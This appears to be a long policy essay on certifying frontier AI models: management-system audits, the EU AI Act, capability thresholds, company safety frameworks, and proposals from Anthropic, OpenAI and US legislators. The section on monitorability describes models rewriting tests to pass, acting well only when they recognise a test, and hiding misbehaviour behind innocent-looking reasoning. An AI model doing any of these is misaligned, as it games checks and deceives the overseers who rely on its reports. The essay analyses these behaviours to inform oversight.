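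The certificate does not show that anyone outside Ostler tested a model. Auditors may read a test report that gives a 46% success rate, and may ask how the staff obtained that figure, without running any of the tasks themselves. If the engineers used a poor prompt and missed half of what the model could do, the record could still be complete, on time and signed by the right person.

EY CertifyPoint (2026) states on a quality-management certificate for Google's cloud business that the document is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation, citing the limits of sampling, and forbids the company from using the certificate to label products. The certificate covers a different standard from the one for AI management systems, but certification bodies apply the same general rules to both.

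*AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, makes a stronger case for these certificates. They argue that deep neural networks are too unpredictable for assessors to judge directly with current methods, and that a management system partly compensates by controlling where a company deploys a model and monitoring its inputs and outputs. They call certified management systems "the only trust anchor available" for such models. Their argument seems reasonable for a model with a known use in a controlled setting, such as sorting parts on a production line. Certification helps less with a general-purpose model whose weights someone might steal, or which has a dangerous capability nobody has noticed.

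### Certifying the model itself

A product certifier works to ISO/IEC 17065 and can combine several activities. For an AI system, it could audit the provider, inspect the technical documents and have a laboratory test the model. It follows a scheme, a set of rules that identifies what to assess, which requirements apply and how to check them. ISO/IEC 42006 lets a product certifier use an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the provider's management system, which avoids checking the same things twice.

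The laboratory works to ISO/IEC 17025, which requires it to use validated methods, evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements and, if it reports a pass or a fail, state the decision rule it applied. Ostler's own testing did not have to meet any of these requirements. But two independent, accredited laboratories could still report different scores for the same weights while following their own procedures. If one gives the model a single attempt at each task and the other gives it ten, they could report 46% and 61%.

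Kuch and Kirmes therefore think that the general rules for certification are already good enough for AI, but that it is still unclear what to measure. Assessors need measurands, which are quantities defined precisely enough that different people can measure them and compare the results. Their examples are dataset bias and model robustness, which have no agreed measurand or threshold. They also distinguish the tests developers use to improve a system from those used to assess conformity, which have to work across many systems and may need common reference datasets.

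ISO and IEC are drafting ISO/IEC 42007, which will give guidance to people who want to design certification schemes for AI systems. Because it is guidance, it will not set a pass mark for any property of an AI system. The committee ballot began on 20 November 2025, according to *ISO/IEC CD 42007* (2025) from ISS, the Serbian standards institute. *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, lists a draft international standard of August 2026 with comments due by 3 November. ISO also lists the project as being in the enquiry phase.

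An early working draft, ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), records a disagreement over how far to rely on ISO/IEC 42001. Some experts favoured certifying the AI system and its provider's management system together. Others objected to any reliance on management systems, because the organisation sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks in ways that may fall short of what other people would accept.

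The draft also lists 25 properties that a scheme could assess, including accuracy, robustness, controllability and truthfulness, but not capability. The list is open, so a scheme owner could add capability, but the drafters warned that any property that can't be described in a measurable way would have to be left out.

### The AI Act's two routes

The AI Act makes conformity assessment compulsory for high-risk systems before they go on the market. Under Article 43, there are two main routes.

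Under the first route, internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process against the Act, with no outside assessor involved. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the system.

On the second route, the provider applies to a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. Kuch and Kirmes describe this route as an audit of the quality management system plus an inspection of the technical documentation. Under Annex VII of the Act, the notified body can also ask for more tests or carry them out itself, and it can request access to the trained model and its parameters if other checks prove insufficient. ISO/IEC 42001 gives auditors no comparable right.

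Providers use internal control for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring, so they can lawfully sell these systems based on their own declaration. For biometric systems, they can choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise they must go to a notified body. AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices, follows the procedure in that law.

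General-purpose models follow neither route. The Act requires their providers to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones, must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Providers can rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The European Commission supervises them and can evaluate a model itself, but the Act does not require a certificate or a notified body's approval before release.

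If Ostler sold a recruitment tool built on its own model, the tool would need a conformity assessment as a high-risk system. The model would remain under the separate rules, even if it were far more dangerous than the tool.

### A self-certification of an emotion recogniser

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes an attempt to assess a real system, the software behind the art installation RIOT. A webcam captures a visitor's face, and the film changes with the emotions the software detects. Emotion recognition counts as high-risk under the AI Act. The original software was no longer under development, so the researchers rebuilt it and started from the rebuilt version.

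The researchers assessed it with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which works like a long questionnaire about a system's technical properties. The catalogue has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The researchers covered only reliability and fairness, partly because they lacked time.

The rebuilt model sorted faces into four emotions and was right about 54% of the time, against the 25% expected from guessing. Testing also showed that it gave its chosen answer an average probability of only about 27%, a problem the accuracy figure had hidden. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, was 1.38. The maximum for four answers is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the probabilities were spread almost equally across the four emotions. This may be partly because the original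 network's training did not push its outputs to behave like probabilities.

The training data also lacked labels for race, age and gender, which made a fairness check impossible. The researchers added labels and another dataset, enlarged the network from about 1,700 adjustable values to more than 300,000, and trained it on images altered to simulate poor lighting, blur and head coverings. Accuracy rose to 68%, above their 60% minimum. Average confidence rose to 79% and entropy fell to 0.53.

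Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved system satisfied the catalogue on both dimensions. Some of their judgements are debatable, and a different assessor could have failed the system on the same results. They considered a difference in accuracy of almost 8 percentage points between racial groups acceptable. Accuracy was only 46% for people aged 70 and over, but they found no more data for that group and noted that older people were not the installation's main audience. The new model also appears somewhat overconfident, since its average confidence is about 11 points above its accuracy, but they counted the increase in confidence as an improvement.

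Even a flawless result would not have made the system legally compliant. The harmonised standards were incomplete, so the researchers could not claim a presumption of conformity, and the Fraunhofer catalogue is neither a harmonised standard nor one of the Act's assessment procedures. A provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation, monitoring after sale and an EU declaration of conformity. Because emotion recognition falls under biometrics, the lack of standards would also have prevented the provider from using internal control and required an assessment by a notified body.

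EN 18286 has since provided the missing standard for the quality management system. It does not specify how accurate an emotion recogniser must be or how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

The study is still good evidence for testing. The researchers had previously assessed the original system, mainly from documents, and found several gaps but missed the low confidence. But their model was tiny and had only four possible answers, and they had labelled photographs. Choosing what to test would be much harder for a frontier model, which can attempt almost any task that someone can put into words.

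### When the model changes after the audit

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation, so Ostler could replace every one of its models during the three years and keep the certificate. Ostler has to tell the certification body about significant changes to the management system, and the body can hold a special audit. A new model probably would not count, since the certified process exists to produce new models. This is convenient for a company that releases models every few months, but it could release and withdraw a model before an auditor's next visit.

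A product certificate covers a particular system. If Ostler retrains the model, even slightly, its weights are no longer the ones the laboratory tested. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) considers conventional one-off assessments poorly suited to AI systems that keep changing, and doubts that certifying the management system is enough on its own.

The 2024 working draft of ISO/IEC 42007 left open how much a provider could change a system before it needed a new assessment. Its section on patches and updates included the note "Not sure how to tackle this". One possibility it raised was that a certificate might stay valid unless the system became less robust or less secure. That rule would suit many ordinary products, but it would miss improvements in what the model can do, which are the changes that matter for a capability limit.

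The AI Act partly addresses this for high-risk systems by requiring a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider planned them and described them in the documentation for the first assessment. The maker of a medical scanner might declare that it will retrain the software each month on new images and show that accuracy stays within a stated range. Ostler would find this harder, because developers cannot reliably predict how much a round of training will improve a model at finding software flaws.

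A better tool can enable a model to exceed a capability limit without any change to its weights, so a certificate would also need to state the tools and prompts used in the test. The certifier would have to decide when a new tool requires a new test.

Testing every version also raises a statistical problem. Suppose a laboratory enforces Ostler's original limit of 50% with 200 fresh tasks per test and a lenient rule that passes any score of 50% or less. If Ostler's model has a true success rate of 55%, it has roughly a 9% chance of passing by luck. If Ostler submits ten slightly different versions with the same true rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 60%. A strict rule that requires a score of 43% or less reduces that chance to below 1%. Under either rule, the laboratory would need 2,000 tasks that Ostler had never seen to test all ten versions.

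## The case for tying safeguards to capability thresholds

Ostler's managers could raise X at a review because no outside rule attached any requirement to X. Some people favor a standard of the form "a model that can do X must have safeguards Y". Ostler could still build a more capable model, but it would also have to build the safeguards, and an assessor could check both.

A rule like this avoids some of the problems with a general limit on capability. It doesn't require a single measure of everything a model can do, because each danger can have its own test, and nobody has to decide how capable is too capable. For example, a developer has to pay for extra security and monitoring only if its models can help someone break into a computer.

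Companies already promise in their frontier safety frameworks to tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls these promises "if-then commitments" and compares them to a minimum viable product, an early version released to learn what is wrong with it. The case for a threshold standard depends a good deal on how well those frameworks have worked.

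### What the frameworks contain

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve have since published frameworks. A typical framework picks a few dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. For each, it describes a worrying level of capability, explains how the company will test for it, and lists the safeguards the company will add if a model reaches that level.

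Companies differ in who makes the decision. In the 2025 versions, Anthropic gave it to a Responsible Scaling Officer together with the chief executive. OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group, and Google had an AGI Safety Council.

They also word their thresholds differently, even for the same danger. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a threshold for help with biological weapons:

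| Developer | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Not stated in the threshold; the help must be "significant" |
| OpenAI ("High" level) | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | What they could do with the tools of 2021 |
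| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Reference scenarios chosen by the company |

A model that can guide a biology graduate through growing a known pathogen but cannot help spread it would probably cross OpenAI's threshold. It might not cross Anthropic's, which also mentions deploying the weapon. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm would follow, so the company would need an estimate of how many people might try. None of the three gives a number, so the wording would fail the European test of being objectively verifiable.

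Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. The new version relies on safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, and drops the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This episode is a problem for anyone who hopes voluntary thresholds will be enough. A company that stops alone loses ground and may not make the world any safer, because its competitors continue. But supporters of a standard can use the same episode to argue for one. If every frontier developer had to have the required safeguards before passing a capability threshold, a company that stopped would not lose ground to the others, at least among those the rule could reach.

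### What risk-management standards would add

Companies wrote these frameworks quickly and largely from scratch, although other industries have had risk management standards for decades. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo led by researchers at Oxford, compares the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000 (the general standard on managing risk), its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, and safety documents such as the standard for medical devices. It mostly leaves aside ISO/IEC 42001.

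They found the same outline in both, in which someone is responsible for risk, and the company assesses the dangers against criteria, decides what to do about them, and revises the arrangements from time to time.

The frameworks do some things better than the general standards. They name particular dangers and the events that trigger an evaluation. Some include outside testing or channels for reporting serious incidents, both of which the general standards rarely or never cover. Companies can also update their frameworks quickly, whereas ISO reviews its standards every five years and IEC's review period ranges from three to twelve years, which is a long time in AI.

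The standards are better than the frameworks at making a company explain its reasoning. Under a risk-management standard, a company defines risk, searches systematically for dangers it hasn't thought of, and connects its test results to how likely and how severe the harm would be. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks often leave these steps implicit. Most frameworks also include little about whether the people in charge of risk will have enough staff and money.

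Under their recommendations, Ostler would have to explain why X is 50% and not 40%, and what harm it expects from a model at that level. Before the test, it would list its options (continue, strengthen the safeguards, stop development or withhold the release) and say what it will do if the evidence is unclear. Ostler's managers could still raise X after a bad result, but they would have to contradict a written argument about harm, which is harder than changing a number that was never justified.

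### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI tried to measure how much the frameworks commit companies to. They drew up 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on every criterion and published the quotation and reasoning behind each score.

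Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a hypothetical company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
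| Overall | 18% | 54% |

So a company could triple the median score without inventing anything. Governance has the most room for improvement, and a management-system standard already covers much of it. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Certification would do less for risk analysis, which includes choosing the thresholds. Even the imaginary company scores only 39% there.

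Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. They tend to use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Many also say they "may consider" pausing development, and promise unspecified future safeguards. Several judge their risk relative to what competitors are doing. If each company's rule lets it be as dangerous as the others, they can all become more dangerous without breaking their rules.

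The scores measure what a company has published, and it may do more or less than it writes down. Some companies that scored zero on internal audit may do more than they publish, because any company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must have carried out an internal audit of something. The scoring also gives credit for having a commitment, whether or not it is a good one. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others. Campos also co-wrote the scoring study and the Oxford memo, so it isn't surprising that the two find similar faults. I would not read much into the difference between scores of 18% and 22%, but the vagueness is easy to confirm from the quotations.

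### Capability is not the same as risk

A capability threshold indicates how capable a model is, and a developer then uses that to decide whether the risk is acceptable. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) object that thresholds have come to stand in for risk acceptance criteria, which are supposed to state how much risk is tolerable, and that thresholds neglect the context in which people use the model.

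Suppose a regulator will tolerate $10 million a year in damage from cyberattacks carried out with any one model. The expected damage is roughly the number of attempts a year, times the share that succeed because of the model, times the average loss from a successful attack. Suppose also that 10% of attempts succeed because of Ostler's model, and that the average loss is $2 million.

| How Ostler releases the model | Attempts per year | Expected damage |
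|---|---|---|
| To a small group of vetted customers | 20 | $4 million |
| To the public through its own website | 200 | $40 million |
| As weights that anyone can download | 2,000 | $400 million |

The model's capability is the same in all three rows. With vetted customers, Ostler is within the tolerance and needs no further safeguards. On the public website, it needs safeguards that stop at least three-quarters of attempts, to bring the damage down to $10 million. If it publishes the weights, it would have to stop 97.5% of attempts, but would have little means of doing so because users can remove the safeguards. A standard based only on whether the model had reached X would treat all three cases alike.

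One reply is that nobody knows these figures. Ostler can count how many tasks its model solves, but it can only guess how many people will try to misuse the model. Ziosi and colleagues themselves describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for models whose abilities depend on prompts and tools. A capability threshold is cruder than a risk threshold, but an assessor can test today whether a model has crossed it. It also covers sudden changes in context, such as when a thief copies the weights of a model that Ostler meant for twenty customers, after which the model could reach anyone.

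These points support using capability as the trigger, but a standard could still require different safeguards for different kinds of release. It could also require developers to publish their risk estimates, however rough, so that others could challenge them.

In December 2024, before any of these studies appeared, Karnofsky gave a broader answer to complaints about rigour. He expected early commitments to be poorly explained and often revised. He argued that mature methods could take decades to develop, so companies should start with something rough and improve it. In his view, critics would do better to ask how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists its open questions and eventually settles them.

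His argument is persuasive for a company's own policy, but less persuasive as a defence of what has happened since, because revisions can weaken commitments as well as strengthen them. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that did weaken them without a clear justification. Without a log of changes, an outsider can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. It is also an odd argument for a formal standard, which people adopt partly because it stays the same for a while.

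### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

The EU partly solves this problem by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models who sign the AI Act's Code of Practice to send a framework to the EU's AI Office. The Code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, sets out what the framework must contain.

For each serious risk, the developer has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. It may add other measures, such as an estimate of the risk or how inclined the model is to misbehave. At least one tier must lie above anything the developer's model has reached, so that the developer always has a plan for the next tier. For each tier, the developer explains which safeguards it will need and estimates when it will get there. It also has to leave a safety margin when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, it has to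 take measures such as adding safeguards or withholding the model.

Some vague wording in the 2025 frameworks would be hard to defend under these rules. For example, "significant help" can't be measured until someone specifies a test. But the developer still decides where each tier begins and what counts as acceptable, much as under ISO/IEC 42001. The AI Office can at least compare the frameworks and ask why they differ, so developers are in a weaker position than Ostler was with its certificate.

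### Anthropic's proposals for legislation

Anthropic has proposed going further, in two steps. Its plan, published in June 2026 and summarised in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is aimed mainly at the US federal government. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. They would cover four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three worse.

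Developers would test their models, publish the results, secure their whole development environment and have at least one independent evaluator review their work. The Decoder article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. The government could block or deter deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, with fines linked to the company's global revenue.

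The main rules Anthropic proposes do not set a level of capability at which particular safeguards become compulsory. They base the duty to comply on training compute, and the government's power to block on a judgement about risk. Anthropic does want an annual review of the criteria and, according to The Decoder, an eventual move from compute thresholds to capability thresholds, because developers will probably need less compute over time to train a dangerous model.

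Anthropic's chief executive moved closer to a threshold rule on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess a new frontier model when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
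- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- **Speed limits on self-improvement.** Developers would wait before using a much more capable model to build its successors.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Regulators would block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

The largest change since June concerns timing, because regulators could step in during training or internal use and not only at deployment.

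Amodei's pacing principle is the one that resembles "a model that can do X must have safeguards Y". An Associated Press report published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as wanting to block models that reach thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers this to a cap on computing power and would have a qualified agency set the thresholds. ISO/IEC 42001 and the Code of Practice both leave that choice to the developer. Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds, so the agency would still have to choose them.

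### A waiting period does something else

The pacing principle is different from the speed limit, though both would slow a developer down. The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with no human involvement. Human researchers would get time to study a new model before it helped make the next one. Safety work would be exempt.

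Suppose Ostler finishes a much more capable model on 1 March and must wait 90 days before using it to develop a successor. On 30 May the wait ends, regardless of the model's capability or Ostler's security, and its engineers may proceed unless the agency extends the wait or another rule applies. The pacing principle sets no end date. If the model has reached the threshold and Ostler's security is inadequate, training or release stays blocked until the security improves.

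The wait slows Ostler more when the new model is more useful. Suppose its engineers would need eight months to build a successor with their old tools, or six with the new model's help. If they use the old tools for the first three months, they complete three-eighths of the work, and the remaining five-eighths takes 3.75 months with the new model. The total is 6.75 months, so the rule delays them by about three weeks. If the new model could do the whole job in one month, the same wait would increase the total to about 3.6 months. The rule therefore has the most effect when AI is doing most of the work, which is the situation Amodei is worried about.

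This concern has become more immediate. WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

A waiting period doesn't need a value for X, so a legislature could adopt it sooner. But it applies only to models that are "much more capable" than the last, and someone has to measure that too. A developer could try to avoid the waiting period by releasing several small improvements instead of one large one.

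The pacing principle, by contrast, would limit capability wherever nobody could yet build the safeguards. This makes it similar to the shared limit OpenAI has proposed.

Anthropic is testing parts of this on itself. Mynavi News reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving the next generation. It has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, and may delay it further if its safety work isn't ready. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. That is probably the honest way to describe them after the February rewrite. He also accepts that self-regulation is not enough.

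Critics doubt that his legislation would be enough either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but doesn't see how to specify a report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic already keeps a compliance framework for California's SB 53 separate from its own policy. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise the regulator as little as they can. A standard that specified what companies must promise would limit their freedom to do this.

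Others reject the approach. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that safety experts think the proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. The disagreement is partly about whether adequate safeguards exist for very capable models. If they don't, a threshold rule would have much the same effect as Casar's ban if strictly enforced, but almost no effect if a regulator accepted weak safeguards because no better ones were available.

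### What a threshold standard would have to contain

A usable standard would need at least six clauses. The table gives an example of each for Ostler's software-flaw test, with invented figures.

| Clause | What it has to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities covered | Which abilities count, and how to add new ones | Finding and exploiting software flaws without human help |
| Tests | Tasks, tools, number of attempts, effort at elicitation | 200 unseen tasks, ten attempts at each, with the best tools available to the developer |
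| Triggers | The threshold, the decision rule and when to test | Threshold of 50%; duties begin at a measured 33%; four tests during training and one before release |
| Safeguards | What they must achieve, for each kind of release | On a public website, stop at least 75% of misuse attempts; protect the weights against a stated class of attacker |
| Records | What the developer keeps, and what it publishes | Scores, prompts, tools, failed tests and approvals; a public summary |
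| Review | Who may change the figures, and how often | An agency reviews them every year and publishes its reasons |

The trigger is well below the 50% threshold for two reasons. A test with 200 tasks has a margin of error of about 7 points. The model also keeps improving between tests, and if it might gain 10 points before the next one, Ostler has to act at 50 − 7 − 10 = 33%. Testing more often would allow a higher trigger. This assumes that the tests measure the danger reasonably well, which is disputed.

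The safeguards clause needs its own test, because a requirement for "appropriate monitoring" would be no easier to check than the frameworks are. Suppose a laboratory makes 400 attempts to misuse the model and the safeguards stop 320 (80%). The margin of error is about 4 points, so the safeguards pass a 75% requirement even under a strict rule. But real attackers may be more inventive than the laboratory, and they can share whatever works. The laboratory would have to repeat the test as new attacks appeared, even if Ostler never changed the model.

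An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could check most of the records clause now. Checking the tests and the safeguards would require a competent laboratory, and who runs it matters a great deal.

The review clause has to account for standards bodies moving more slowly than AI developers. One way is to put the definitions and procedures in the standard and the threshold figures in a separate annex that an agency can revise each year. The agency should be able to lower a threshold quickly when a new danger appears. Raising one should take longer and require published evidence that the safeguards at the old level worked.

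## The case for a shared limit on how capable models may become

Under a threshold rule, a developer may continue as soon as it has the required safeguards. Some people instead want developers to agree on a capability level that none will exceed until they have met stated conditions. They worry partly that people could lose control even when a model does exactly what its developers intended, a case that threshold rules leave out.

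OpenAI made the case for a shared limit in November 2026. Its statement *People must remain in control of the future* sets out the principles. In a longer essay that OpenAI published on 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asks for an industry standard.

### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI wants AI to empower people and leave them in control, and gives this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. It wants companies to keep competing for customers and countries to keep competing for security. But it argues that everyone shares an interest in how developers handle superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so developers should agree on standards for handling it.

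OpenAI's first principle is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI argues that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, even if it is perfectly aligned with the goals its developers intended.

Suppose a finance minister asks such a system to redesign the tax code, and it produces 4,000 pages that no official can follow. The system's last fifty recommendations all turned out well. The minister can still refuse, but she can't tell when she should. She is no longer really making the decision, even though nobody has deceived her and the system is pursuing her goals.

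OpenAI would relax these limits as confidence in safety, security and alignment methods grows, and as people become more capable.

The second principle is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. This is close to Amodei's pacing principle. OpenAI wants the standards to accommodate different technical approaches and to apply consistently, but accepts that interpreting them will take some judgement. That would make it harder to write requirements that assessors always agree on.

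Shared standards would remove the competitive disadvantage a company faces when it stops development alone. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, that the pause put it at a real disadvantage against competitors, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

Pachocki wants an agreement soon because he thinks AI could produce a sudden run of results in pretraining research as early as 2027, as OpenAI's models recently did in mathematics. He expects AI to speed up work on alignment and monitoring too, but probably not by enough. He therefore proposes a first limit and a concrete milestone that developers must reach before they go past it.

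### Why monitorability comes first

OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, which is how well people can follow and check a model's reasoning and behaviour. Many current models work through a problem in writing before answering, producing a text called a chain of thought. A monitor, often another model, checks this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and final answers. For example, if a model makes a failing program pass its tests by rewriting the tests, the result may look like a repair, but the chain of thought may show that the model changed the tests.

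The statement's brief reason for this choice is that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Pachocki's essay suggests another reason. He expects the main current methods of auditing alignment to work less well on future models, partly because those models will more often recognise when they are being tested or trained. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, so good results are weaker evidence that it is aligned. Assessors would have a better chance of detecting this if they could follow the model's reasoning.

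Monitorability could also get worse. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) warns that it may be fragile under different training procedures, different data or further scaling. The paper proposes a metric and three types of evaluation to track it, which standards bodies could use as a starting point. Pachocki co-wrote the paper, but the milestone he suggests in his essay is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, so he apparently doesn't expect the present method to be good enough.

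Even a good monitor addresses only some of the dangers. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the monitor. A developer might also train a model to avoid suspicious-looking reasoning and end up with one that misbehaves just as often but writes innocent explanations. A test of monitorability would have to detect this, or a developer could score better by making the problem worse.

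### A ban in law

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent legal ban on superintelligence, with no milestone that would lift it. They announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released it on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill had no number at that point.

The sponsors of the proposed ban on artificial superintelligence don't trust developers to stop themselves. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and says none of them has taken meaningful steps to back those promises up. OpenAI can now point to its September pause, but that pause is voluntary and OpenAI can end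 it when it chooses.

The bill defines superintelligence in two ways and bans developing or deploying a system that meets either definition. The sponsors' descriptions changed during September. The table compares an early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with the later press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

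| Part of the definition | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance | Exceeds human cognitive performance |
| Breadth | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains |
| Modified systems | Covers a system that someone could easily modify to reach this level | Not mentioned |
| Alternative test | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Can destroy or disempower humanity |

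The change of wording could decide whether a model is legal. Suppose officials divide human thinking into 20 fields, and a model is better than people in nine, equal in five and worse in six. It matches or exceeds people in 14 fields, which is probably a "broad range", so the earlier wording would probably ban it. The later wording would allow it, because the model exceeds people in only nine fields, less than half. But if officials split mathematics, one of those nine, into four fields and the model is better than people in all four, it exceeds them in 12 of 23 fields, more than half, and the later wording would ban it too.

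The alternative test avoids this counting, but it requires someone to show that a system could destroy or disempower humanity, and that can't be tried in a laboratory.

The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call, it would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public deployment. The bill also targets "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as a system's ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify its own functions.

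Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the bill calls the corporate death penalty, which means forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump told the United Nations the day before the bill's release that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Casar was still promoting the bill on 30 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors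 will have to reintroduce it.

The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, have taken a position between a permanent ban and OpenAI's limit. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a separate bill from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes their call for a prohibition that would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely, and strong public support for building it. Like OpenAI's limit, this prohibition could end, but a technical milestone alone would not end it.

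### If the safeguards work

OpenAI's two principles could conflict. If Ostler shows that its monitor catches nearly all misconduct by a new model, it may continue under the second principle, but the next model might still be too far beyond people under the first. OpenAI says the limits can evolve as confidence in safety methods grows, which seems to mean that Ostler could continue. If good enough safeguards always raise the limit, it isn't obvious what the first principle adds.

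A demonstration that a model's safeguards work may be less trustworthy for more capable models, because people have to judge it and will do so less reliably as models move further beyond them. If no person can follow a model's reasoning, another AI has to read it, and then someone has to check that AI. A successful test at one level of capability is therefore weak evidence that safeguards will work at a much higher level. This supports a series of limits set close together, with a new demonstration at each, but it doesn't support a permanent ban unless people become unable to judge any further demonstration.

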